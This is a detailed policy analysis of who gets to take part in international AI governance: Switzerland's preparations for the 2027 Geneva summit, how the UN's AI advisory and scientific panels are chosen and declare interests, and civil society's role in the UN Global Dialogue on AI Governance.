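Switzerland began preparing early for the Geneva summit. On 1 April 2026, nearly fifteen months beforehand, two Swiss ambassadors moderated a roundtable at GenAI Zürich, a conference on applied AI. The ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss organisation that works on technology and peace, hosted it at the Swiss government's request (ICT4Peace, 2026).

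The roundtable was invite-only. People could apply on the event page, GenAI Zürich's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap*, but the hosts had to approve each registration. The page describes the guests as leaders from policy, research and industry.

The hosts published the participants' names. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) gives the total as 42. The list includes staff of Amazon's cloud business, NVIDIA and Swisscom, and many researchers from the federal technical university ETH. The civil society participants were ICT4Peace itself and a few others, such as Girls Can Code. No trade union or consumer organisation is on the list, and neither is AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch, which had signed the letter before the Paris summit.

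People who were not at the roundtable could submit written input, and the organisers had received 55 submissions when they wrote their report. The open call did not by itself bring in a very different group, since the respondents include employees of Google, IBM, NVIDIA, SAP and Sony. Companies have staff who follow such calls, while a small charity may never hear of one.

The organisers applied the Chatham House Rule to the roundtable and the written input, so their report gives the arguments without attributing them. They acknowledge its limits and do not present it as a representative survey. They wrote it for a meeting in Bern on 13 April, less than two weeks after the roundtable, when summit plans were still at an early stage. That is much better timing than a consultation that ends a few weeks before the event.

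Several participants in this closed roundtable wanted the Swiss government to be transparent about how it sets the summit's agenda and selects guests. They warned against letting the summit become a closed club or a collection of unconnected side events, and thought the process needed enough structure to produce coherent results.

A second meeting reached a more international group. On 6 May, MAP-AI held an online workshop with Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, which is helping to organise the summit. More than 65 people took part, in five regional groups. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that Swiss officials said the summit's format, date and scope were still open. They wanted people and companies from poorer countries to be heard, and said they were working out how to make the summit inclusive.

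Participants asked for a formal role in agenda-setting and for an explanation of how the organisers would use their input. They also wanted working groups, sessions in languages other than English, and ways to take part remotely. The officials listened, but the published account records no commitment on these points.

Public statements since then have been friendly and general. In June, Swiss officials told the Indian news site ThePrint that the summit would be an inclusive platform. On 6 July, Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for truly multistakeholder processes in AI governance in a speech to the first UN Global Dialogue, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He spoke for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and said the UN should set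 an example in its own practices, according to La Télé.

Critics can now hold Switzerland to the same standard. Rösti's own department is one of the two that are organising the Geneva summit.

In August the government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reported that the government expects to spend nearly six million francs and has said that sponsors will have no influence. This promise is welcome, but it does not cover companies that influence a summit by taking part in it.

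The Swiss Federal Office of Communications promises in its official outline, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), to bring together governments, international organisations, academia, companies and civil society. It also announces "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations before the summit that are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Organisations can propose their own events. One approved event was a conference near Lausanne on 10 November about Switzerland's dependence on American and Chinese AI, described in C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026).

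An organisation cannot tell from any of this whether it will get into the summit itself. The August outline does not state who may register or whether leaders will again meet on a closed day, and as of early December 2026 the government does not appear to have announced anything more on access. digitalswitzerland, a Swiss association that promotes digital business, tells its network in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* to get involved through a side event in Geneva and the Road to Geneva programme.

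Switzerland still has more than six months, so it would be unfair to treat an unfinished plan as a refusal. But hosts settle questions like these well before the summit opens. If the rules come out only in May, they will be of little use to organisations that need visas or outside funding.

### Visas, travel costs and dates

Opening a summit to civil society helps only the groups that can get there. Gupta reported that hotel rooms in New Delhi were reaching $6,000 a night around the summit. Most visitors must have paid far less, but a shortage of rooms affects small organisations first, since they tend to book late and have nobody to cover the bill.

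Summit dates can also keep people away. The New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, so many people in China and in Muslim communities had to choose between attending and being with their families. Hosts can easily avoid such clashes by checking for major holidays before they announce the dates.

Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world, and travellers from many poorer countries need a visa to enter Switzerland. Participants in the MAP-AI workshop asked for travel funding and help with visas more consistently than for anything else. They pointed out that consulates refuse some visa applications, and that the organisations closest to AI's effects can rarely afford the journey. Those from poorer countries called the funding a prerequisite for taking part. Some written submissions to the Zurich organisers made similar requests, including fast-track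 visas and financial compensation.

Travel grants of 3,000 francs each for 100 people would cost Switzerland 300,000 francs, or about 5% of its planned summit budget. Private projects can pay for some of the travel, as MAP-AI did in New Delhi, but then the sponsor decides who goes. Only the host government can speed up visas, and it needs to send invitations early enough for people to apply.

Switzerland announced the dates of the Geneva summit almost a year ahead, so organisations can plan and look for funding. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists PAIRS and the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good conference as taking place alongside the summit, so visitors could attend several events in one trip. More people would also need hotel rooms in Geneva on the same days in June.

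## How the UN's expert panels on AI are chosen and how they work

Organisations need an invitation to take part in a summit. The UN's two expert bodies on AI instead consist of individuals who serve in a personal capacity and don't represent an employer or a government. Outside groups can still nominate candidates, submit evidence and check members for conflicts of interest. To do this well, they need the UN to publish its selection criteria, its working methods and members' declarations of interest.

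### The call for the Advisory Body

The Secretary-General proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, but the UN did not publicly call for members until 2023, and it allowed three weeks for nominations. The UN planned to assess each nominee's "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute". It did not define suitability or describe the mix of members it wanted.

In August 2023, while the call was still open, 28 civil society groups objected in a letter to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. Global Partners Digital, a signatory that works on human rights in digital policy, published the text in *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Other signatories included Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Nigeria Network of NGOs.

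Critics argued that three weeks was too short for civil society networks to agree on joint candidates. A network has to pick a nomination committee, collect names and review them. This process can bring forward people the UN might otherwise overlook. A short deadline favours candidates whom a large institution is ready to nominate.

The signatories asked the UN to allow six more weeks and to publish the criteria and, afterwards, the nominations. They also asked it to commit to including civil society, since the call had said only that the UN "may" do so.

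The UN convened the Body on 26 October, eight weeks after the original deadline of 31 August. A six-week extension would have left only two weeks to choose the members, so the UN probably refused one. Civil society got seats on the Body, whose terms of reference provide for members from governments, companies, civil society and academia, with every group represented on an executive committee. The terms appear in the Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024).

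The United Nations was asked to publish the nominations. In its short account of the Body, it gives a total of over 2,000 but does not name the candidates, say how many came from civil society, or explain why the successful ones were chosen.

The Secretary-General alone made the final choice, and member states did not vote on it. The 39 members included Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. Gill was also a member, as was Alondra Nelson, who later criticised the closed day in New Delhi.

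The terms of reference contain no rule on conflicts of interest. They provide for donors to fund the work but do not name them or require the UN to publish what each gave.

### Were the Advisory Body's meetings closed?

The terms of reference neither bar observers from the Body's meetings nor require minutes. They provide only that the Body would have "both in-person and online meetings".

The members' own accounts suggest that the meetings were closed in practice. Speaking to journalists in Davos with other members in January 2024, co-chair James Manyika said that, by one count, the members had held 400 meetings "amongst ourselves" in just over two months (*Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, a near-verbatim UN transcript). That is about six a day, so many must have been calls between a few people. Opening every one to observers would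 have been impractical, but the UN could still have published short notes of the main sessions.

A journalist asked what the members had disagreed about. Manyika replied that members from poorer countries tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out. Some members had wanted to focus on long-term risks and others on present ones. They had also debated how soon to propose new institutions. Marietje Schaake, then at Stanford University, had argued that it would be inappropriate to claim after six weeks that they knew how to govern AI globally. These answers were candid, but they came from a few members after the interim report was published.

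The consultations are better documented. An annex to the final report lists 47 events between January and May 2024, including the World Economic Forum, a visit to Silicon Valley and the Russian Internet Governance Forum. Another annex lists 19 expert sessions, or "deep dives", on subjects such as children, the future of work and human rights. Both lists include dates and titles, but not who took part or what they said.

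The Body also asked Gill's office to survey experts about AI risks and included the results in its report. Of the 348 respondents, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become much more serious or widespread within 18 months. The respondents came from 68 countries, but half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes the United States. The office invited people from its own and the members' networks and then added others through referrals, so the survey mostly reached experts whom the UN or its contacts already knew.

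The final report came out on 19 September 2024. It represents a "majority consensus", meaning that no member had to endorse every point, but readers can't see who disagreed with what. Three days later governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to setting up a scientific panel. They must have negotiated most of that text before the final report appeared, so the Body probably influenced the Compact through the interim report and the consultations.

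Global Partners Digital had supported the members' work throughout the year and welcomed some of the proposals. But Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) warned against putting most of the new work under one UN office. Outside groups can currently approach many UN agencies and forums, and they would have fewer options if a single office turned out to be "more closed and opaque".

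### What resolution 79/325 requires of the Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel in resolution 79/325. The resolution's first three paragraphs cover the panel's work, its members' interests and how those members are chosen.

Paragraph 1 provides for 40 members and an annual report, and lets the Panel issue shorter briefs on particular themes. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs answer questions from the Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue. Paragraph 1 does not specify whether the Panel's meetings are open.

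Under paragraph 2, every candidate must fully disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. The disclosure is part of the nomination, and those appointed must keep it up to date.

The Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures. It probably did not overlook publicity in general, because paragraph 11 of the same resolution calls for donations to the Panel to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The resolution also does not say who should assess the disclosures or what happens when a member has a conflict, such as whether that member must withdraw from drafting a chapter.

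Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General must hold an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria are expertise, a range of disciplines, and balance by region and gender, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.

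The resolution reserves no seats for civil society. While governments were negotiating it, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed two advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society, and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. The Assembly adopted neither proposal. A rights group can therefore contribute to the Panel's work if its candidate is selected or if members choose to consult it as an outside expert.

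### From 2,600 applications to a single list

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* was open for just over five weeks, from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It lists the fields of expertise the UN wanted, from machine learning to ethics and rights, and links to the questions on the application form. This call gave candidates more time and clearer criteria, as the groups that complained in 2023 had asked.

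Some barriers remained, since applications had to be in English and the posts are unpaid. A professor or company researcher can usually do this work on their normal salary, but a small charity would have to give up part of a staff member's time for three years.

Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place on the Panel. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, which Gill leads, reviewed the candidates. He called the review independent, though all three bodies belong to the UN system. They now also provide staff for the Panel's secretariat.

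The Secretary-General sent the Assembly a list of 40 names for the Panel's 40 seats. The Assembly had made earlier appointments that day without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

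Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the United Nations' record of the meeting, contains no reply. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one person without withholding its support from the other 39.

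The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists civil society among the members' backgrounds, along with universities, companies, governments and technical organisations. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero and is its co-president. Four members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

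### How the Panel wrote its first report

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that governments could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel and so adopted a vague text. The Panel's members had to write their own procedures. In the IPCC, which assesses research on climate change, and in its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of all member states decides the rules.

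The UN Panel's members had little time to write their preliminary report. They elected their co-chairs on 3 March 2026 and first met in person in Madrid in April. Ressa told reporters that they wrote the report together in "about a month and a half", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General* on 1 July. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, much of it spent reviewing drafts. The UN Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

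Ressa also said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the group of 40 built "toward the center" and ended up with "the minimum we all agree on". The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes only a "broad consensus" in its disclaimer, which says that no member has to endorse every point. Some members may therefore disagree with parts of the report, and readers can't tell which parts.

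The Panel had full discretion over the content. The UN states in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that UN officials do not review or approve the findings. But Gill and his office coordinate the secretariat. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give that office the role and wanted to involve a wider group of UN agencies, some of which compete with one another for mandates and money.

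### The dispute over the Panel's independence

Before the Panel started work, the United Kingdom's representative asked its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures. On the day the preliminary report launched, the Panel's UN website had menu entries for the report, the members, a timeline, an FAQ and resources, but none for procedures or declarations of interest.

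A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not established its independence. They noted that the Panel's report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. They found no statement of the amounts, the conditions or how much was given in cash and how much in kind, and no declarations of interest from individual members. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel.

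They said explicitly that missing information isn't evidence of capture, but that outsiders can't check without it. Whether naming donors without amounts satisfies paragraph 11 is debatable, but the amounts would be easy to add and would show whether the Panel depends heavily on one donor.

The researchers also criticized the report's science. They objected that the Panel relies heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems. They also objected that the report gives more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members.

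The second objection is about how much weight the report gives each topic, since it does have chapters on human rights, the economy and child safety. The evidence could justify its focus, especially given how fast AI is advancing. But the Panel could have avoided some of the suspicion by explaining how it chose and ranked its topics.

In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in the British newspaper Byline Times in September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Such an acknowledgement can mean that something went wrong, or only that members declared interests and officials dealt with them.

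In its public defence, the UN says that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. The fullest description of how the UN handles these disclosures comes from a commentator, Peter Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*. He writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from work affected by a conflict of interest. He regards this as good practice.

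If Kahl is right, the Panel has some controls, and the UN has gone further than the resolution required. But neither the FAQ nor Kahl's article mentions a plan to publish the declarations or the recusals. That matters for Ukraine's complaint because other governments and the public can't tell whether the UN examined the Russian member's links, or whether it found them acceptable or required safeguards.

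### How other expert bodies handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with three older institutions, which differ considerably in how much they disclose. The European Union's scientific panel on AI, which advises on enforcing the AI Act, is a closer comparison. Its experts should be independent of any AI provider and their declarations should be public, according to the explanatory text of the panel's rules, reproduced on the EU law site Springlex (2025).

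| Body | What happens to experts' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | The agency puts each member's form in a searchable public database |
| World Health Organization | Members' interests are disclosed ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews each form in confidence |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Declarations should be public |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | The UN receives them, with no duty to publish |

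The UN Panel's approach to conflicts of interest is closest to the IPCC's. The IPCC is a reasonable precedent, since both bodies summarise research and neither approves products. But the IPCC has a standing committee to handle such conflicts, and Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to set one up too.

The European Medicines Agency may still be the better model. A few companies build the most capable AI systems and employ many of the leading researchers, so an AI expert is more likely than a climate scientist to have a stake in a company whose products the report discusses. Ressa mentioned that the preliminary report has a box on Anthropic's model Mythos. Oweke adds that some companies that employ Panel members have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Readers of a passage about one company's model would want to know whether any of its writers had worked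 for that company or a competitor, or held shares in either.

Bengio also sits on the EU panel, according to Kahl, so the EU's rules call for a public declaration from him. The UN's rules do not call for one from him as co-chair, though that role seems to need just as much openness.

### The International AI Safety Report

More information is available about the procedures of the International AI Safety Report, a separate expert review of research on the risks of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it after the Bletchley summit. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full version in January 2025.

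The UK government's page for the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* links to a document of principles and procedures meant to ensure "openness of process", among other things. The UN Panel could publish a similar document without asking the Assembly.

Governments are more involved in the International AI Safety Report than in the UN Panel's report. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN may each nominate someone to an advisory panel, whose members advise the chair on content and promote the findings at home. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, last updated in July 2025, lists their names and jobs. Many of the nominees are officials, such as a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, and Gill represents the UN. Nobody on the list works for a rights group, trade union or consumer organisation, so the published procedures haven't given civil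 society a seat on the panel.

The UK has been less open about interests. In April 2025 it announced a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, to provide researchers and writers for the report. Kahl accepts that there were practical reasons for this, since the staff needed to answer to the chair. Officials prepared the conflict-of-interest assessment that British law requires in such cases. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish it or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

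Kahl is concerned that several institutions appoint the same expert and each checks only its own decision, but he makes no allegation against Bengio. Others also have overlapping roles. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, is on the UN Panel and is also India's nominee to the Safety Report, while Kitano and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi sat on the Advisory Body and then became nominees to the Safety Report. Reappointing experienced people has good reasons behind it, but it also means that the same views can reach governments through several reports that look independent. Public declarations that listed each expert's other appointments would let readers judge how independent the reports are.

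### Do scientists need privacy from governments?

The best argument for keeping the Panel's discussions private is that privacy protects members from governments. The members include citizens of China, Iran, Russia and the United States, and some work for institutions that depend on state money. If the Panel published who said what, a member who argued for a finding that embarrassed their own government might face retaliation.

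The IPCC's experience gives some support to this worry. Scientists write its reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. In negotiations over the UN Panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding it, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Panel can publish without any government's consent. Bengio told reporters that even recommending policies would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to provide evidence.

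The preliminary report is blunt in places. The Panel writes that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". It also puts the American share of computing power in the world's top AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Line-by-line approval by the American and Chinese governments might well have softened these passages, although nobody can know what a more open process would have produced. Private negotiation can also soften a text, as Ressa's description of building toward the centre suggests.

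This argument justifies keeping individual remarks confidential, but it is a poor reason to withhold members' financial interests, donors' contributions or the rules for settling disagreements. Publishing those would not reveal what anyone said in a meeting. Public declarations would also help guard against government influence, because they would disclose a member's ties to a ministry or a state bank.

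Publishing declarations of interest has drawbacks. Some candidates may not want strangers to read about their finances, and a member in a repressive country may want to keep an affiliation private for safety. The UN could allow exceptions for safety and publish broad categories of interest instead of exact sums.

Tucker and colleagues also want meeting summaries, records of deliberation and the Panel's responses to expert feedback. Full records would be risky for some members, but summaries without names would be much safer. In 2024, the Advisory Body's members described their main disagreements to journalists, mostly without saying who had taken which side. The Panel could also set out competing scientific views in its report, with the evidence for each, which is already part of its mandate.

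## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: who takes part and who decides

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Scientific Panel presents its reports, is easier to enter than most AI summits because any organisation can apply to attend. But attending doesn't give an organisation a say in the decisions. The two co-chairs write the summary of each session, and governments decide among themselves on a more important text, meant for a UN review in 2027–28.

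### How the drafts changed

Governments negotiated the rules of the Dialogue between January and August 2025. The diplomats running the talks consulted member states on 17 January and 19 February and stakeholders on 18 February, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). In UN documents, "stakeholders" includes companies as well as civil society. After these consultations, governments negotiated the text.

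The UN published drafts, so outsiders can see how the wording on stakeholders changed. Several revisions followed the February paper, including the second and fourth, both titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. The fourth came out in July, and the UN General Assembly adopted the final version in August.

| Version | What follows from the Dialogue | Role of stakeholders |
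|---|---|---|
| February paper | Non-binding outputs | A track of their own, connected to the governments' track |
| Second revision | A chapter on AI in the review of the Global Digital Compact | Part in the Dialogue, none stated for the chapter |
| Fourth revision | A declaration negotiated by governments | May endorse the declaration |
| Final resolution | "Common understandings" agreed by governments | May contribute views beforehand |

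Losing the right to endorse the declaration was probably a smaller setback than it looks. Governments would have finished the text first, so a rights group could have signed or refused but not changed it. Companies could also have advertised their support for principles they had no duty to follow. The final wording at least lets stakeholders submit views before governments agree, though nobody has to tell them what happened to those views.

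The drafts don't show which governments wanted the change. The planned output also became more modest, since "common understandings" need not be issued as a declaration.

The text became more transparent about funding. The second revision invited donations, including for the travel of participants from developing countries, but did not require anyone to disclose them. By the fourth revision, the text required donations to be made public.

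### Where the resolution gives governments the last word

Paragraph 4 of the resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, including safety, human rights, human oversight and open-source AI. Under paragraph 5, each session includes a plenary meeting for governments and stakeholders with a "high-level governmental segment", the Panel's report, and thematic discussions.

Paragraph 6 provided for a launch meeting in New York in September 2025. The programme in the United Nations' *Concept Note High level Multi Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue* (2025) gave civil society a visible role by assigning the closing summary to Joon Baek of the group Youth for Privacy.

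Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write the summary without needing anyone's approval. The United Nations says this design is deliberate and lets every country take part without the constraints of a negotiation. It also means that no government can strike out a point that a rights group has made. But governments have less reason to act on a text they never agreed to. Global Partners Digital notes in *UN AI Governance*, its guide for civil society, that the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight.

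Paragraph 8 requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on common understandings about the priorities for international AI governance. The result goes to the review of the Global Digital Compact, in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

Access could narrow at this stage. A critical speech poses little risk to a government when the meeting ends in a summary by the chairs. Governments have more reason to limit who can listen and suggest changes when they are agreeing on text that others may later quote against them. The resolution calls for open discussions in paragraph 4, but paragraph 8 mentions stakeholders only as a source of contributions.

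This is a prediction based on the wording and on governments' incentives. Paragraph 8 doesn't require the talks to be closed. The co-chairs could publish drafts, as the negotiators did in 2025, or hear from outside groups between rounds.

### Preparing the first session

The UN spent eight months preparing the first Dialogue, with regional, thematic and online consultations. It accepted written submissions until 30 April 2026 and published them. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group.

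The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, proposed themes and a timetable while the consultation was under way. The Centre for Communication Governance and Global Network Initiative (2026) pointed out in their reply to the consultation that this draft came out after the UN had published the submission form. Anyone who had answered promptly would have missed the chance to comment on the draft.

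The consultation's effects might be visible in differences between the times in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* and those in the final programme, which eTrade for all reproduces in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

| Part of the programme | Draft | Final programme |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by governments | 2½ hours | 3½ hours |
| First multistakeholder plenary | 1 hour | 1 hour |
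| Thematic discussions, two at a time | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Discussion of other AI governance initiatives | 1½ hours | 1½ hours |
| Closing multistakeholder plenary | 3 hours | 1½ hours |

In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) and five partner organisations asked for direct exchange between governments and stakeholders instead of "one-way speech delivery formats". The programme later gained an hour of thematic discussion, but it also gained an hour of government statements, and the closing plenary was cut by half. The UN hasn't explained the changes, so it's hard to attribute any of them to the submissions.

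Stakeholders could also apply to co-chair a thematic discussion. The United Nations asked for senior representatives and accepted applications until 28 May, less than six weeks before the session. The four chosen had a more substantial role than speakers.

### Who came to Geneva

Attendance figures for the July session range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. The higher figure appears in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), and in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three academics on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. *Dialogue as Governance* also gives the number of states as nearly 170. The lower figure comes from Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which reports on a meeting with the co-chairs soon after the session.

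The UN's current figure, over 3,000, is the safest to use, since the UN ran the registration and, as CADE reported, the co-chairs' summary has the same number. The academics cite the UN's FAQ for their figure of 4,200, so the UN may have corrected an earlier count. Some of the higher numbers may include people who registered but didn't attend.

Registration closed on 25 June. Every participant had to upload a passport or identity card, and organisations also needed a nomination letter. Some participants from developing countries received help with the cost. The UN lists the contributors to this support as the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations (Friedrich Ebert and Heinrich Böll) and the Slovak foreign ministry. The UN's FAQ doesn't give the amounts or the number of recipients.

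### Three minutes each

Governments had three minutes each for their statements, and heads of state and speakers for groups of countries had five. The organisers set the microphones to switch off automatically. In the automatic transcript of the first day's plenary, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the Kenyan minister's speech stops mid-sentence.

Three and a half hours allows for at most 70 three-minute statements, enough for fewer than half of the 163 delegations. The co-chairs carried the speakers' list over to the second day and invited governments to email their statements. Small states could also have a group speak for them. Under the draft plan, stakeholders could follow these segments but not speak in them.

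The first multistakeholder plenary began by taking comments from the floor. Anyone could raise a hand, and five people spoke before the co-chairs apologised that there was no time for more. Two came from civil society: Luisa Franco Machado, who runs the youth group Equilabs, and a speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity. The others came from a consultancy, a technology park in Kyrgyzstan and an organisation that connects local governments with international bodies.

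Machado asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand and counted perhaps 10 or 15 people. The local government speaker complained that cities were missing from the discussion. One co-chair immediately replied that "no one was set aside, excluded" and hoped that more stakeholders would take part next time. The reply was brief, but civil society groups had asked for this kind of direct exchange.

Whitney Baird, president of the United States Council for International Business, moderated a panel that took up the rest of the session. The panellists were a Nigerian minister, the head of the United Nations University, a Chinese academic, the founder of the company Amini, and Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Chowdhury told the audience that her current work was with a company that grew out of the non-profit. The organisers had promised a panel that included civil society,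 but no panellist spoke mainly for a rights group, union or consumer body.

The thematic discussions offered more time, taking up more of the programme than governments' statements. Governments and stakeholders both signed up in advance to speak, according to the United Nations' record of one discussion. Since two discussions ran at once, an organisation with one delegate had to miss half of them. The UN also counts 59 side events, with about 100 further speakers and moderators.

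The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows governments resuming their statements at 15:00 on the second day, before the closing multistakeholder plenary. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a civil society keynote at the plenary for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of non-profits active in over 60 countries. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), Chima felt "a bit uneasy" about the pressure to build new institutions for AI while older work on governing the internet was unfinished. Chima praised UN forums in which governments and civil society had worked together for years, and urged the Dialogue to learn from them.

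People outside the hall could follow much of the Dialogue. The United Nations (2026) announced a livestream beforehand and later published automatic transcripts, which it says are not official records. It also put governments' written statements online. These sources make the Dialogue far easier to study than the summits, where outsiders often have little more than a guest list and a final declaration.

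### What the summary took from civil society

The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the session, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Five civil society coalitions had sent detailed requests in July, which they published in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The Global Network Initiative belongs to one of these coalitions.

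The summary identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", where the co-chairs saw agreement growing. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the wording, which can be compared with the main requests.

| What the coalitions asked for | What the four areas contain |
|---|---|
| A statement that human rights law already applies to AI | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" |
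| Support for countries to develop and govern AI, as well as use it | Building capacity, "not access alone" |
| Meaningful participation by stakeholders | Stronger "multistakeholder engagement", with no procedure |
| Prohibitions or moratoria on unacceptable uses of AI | None |
| A precautionary approach as the baseline | None |
| Stronger checks on human rights before deployment | None |

The areas of convergence included civil society's general themes more often than its firm demands, as the Paris statement had. These areas are meant to contain points of broad agreement, so a contested demand could appear elsewhere in the summary, and its absence from them does not show that the co-chairs ignored civil society. The inclusion of a theme does not prove that civil society influenced the text either, because many governments had also asked for more capacity and some had raised human rights.

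Governments' statements help explain the cautious wording on rights. The EJIL: Talk! article by three academics found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. But the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in human rights law.

The co-chairs could bridge this gap in a summary that was theirs alone, but in 2027 governments will have to agree on the wording. Civil society's main demands concern the subject on which governments are most divided. The academics think access to AI technology is a more promising basis for common commitments.

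### How outside groups rated access

Global Partners Digital rates the UN process "partly open", the middle of its three ratings, which it defines as "medium barriers that make it harder for civil society to meaningfully participate". The rating is an informed judgement by a group that takes part in these processes, not a score from a published formula. It fits what happened in Geneva, where organisations could register, speak and even co-chair, but had to fund their own travel and compete for very little speaking time.

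The five coalitions thanked the co-chairs and called the first session an important start. But they found that there were limited opportunities to engage directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were not well enough represented. They asked for help with visas, a way to contribute for people who can't attend or don't get a chance to speak, and two weeks' notice of changes to panels. These would be easy to provide, except perhaps the help with visas.

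Aneja and Gupta welcome the wide consultation but argue that evidence from civil society remains "an input into a process whose terms are largely set" by senior officials. They want formal ways for this evidence to shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings. They also criticise the lack of discussion of AI in warfare, but the organisers had little choice because the General Assembly had excluded military uses from the mandate.

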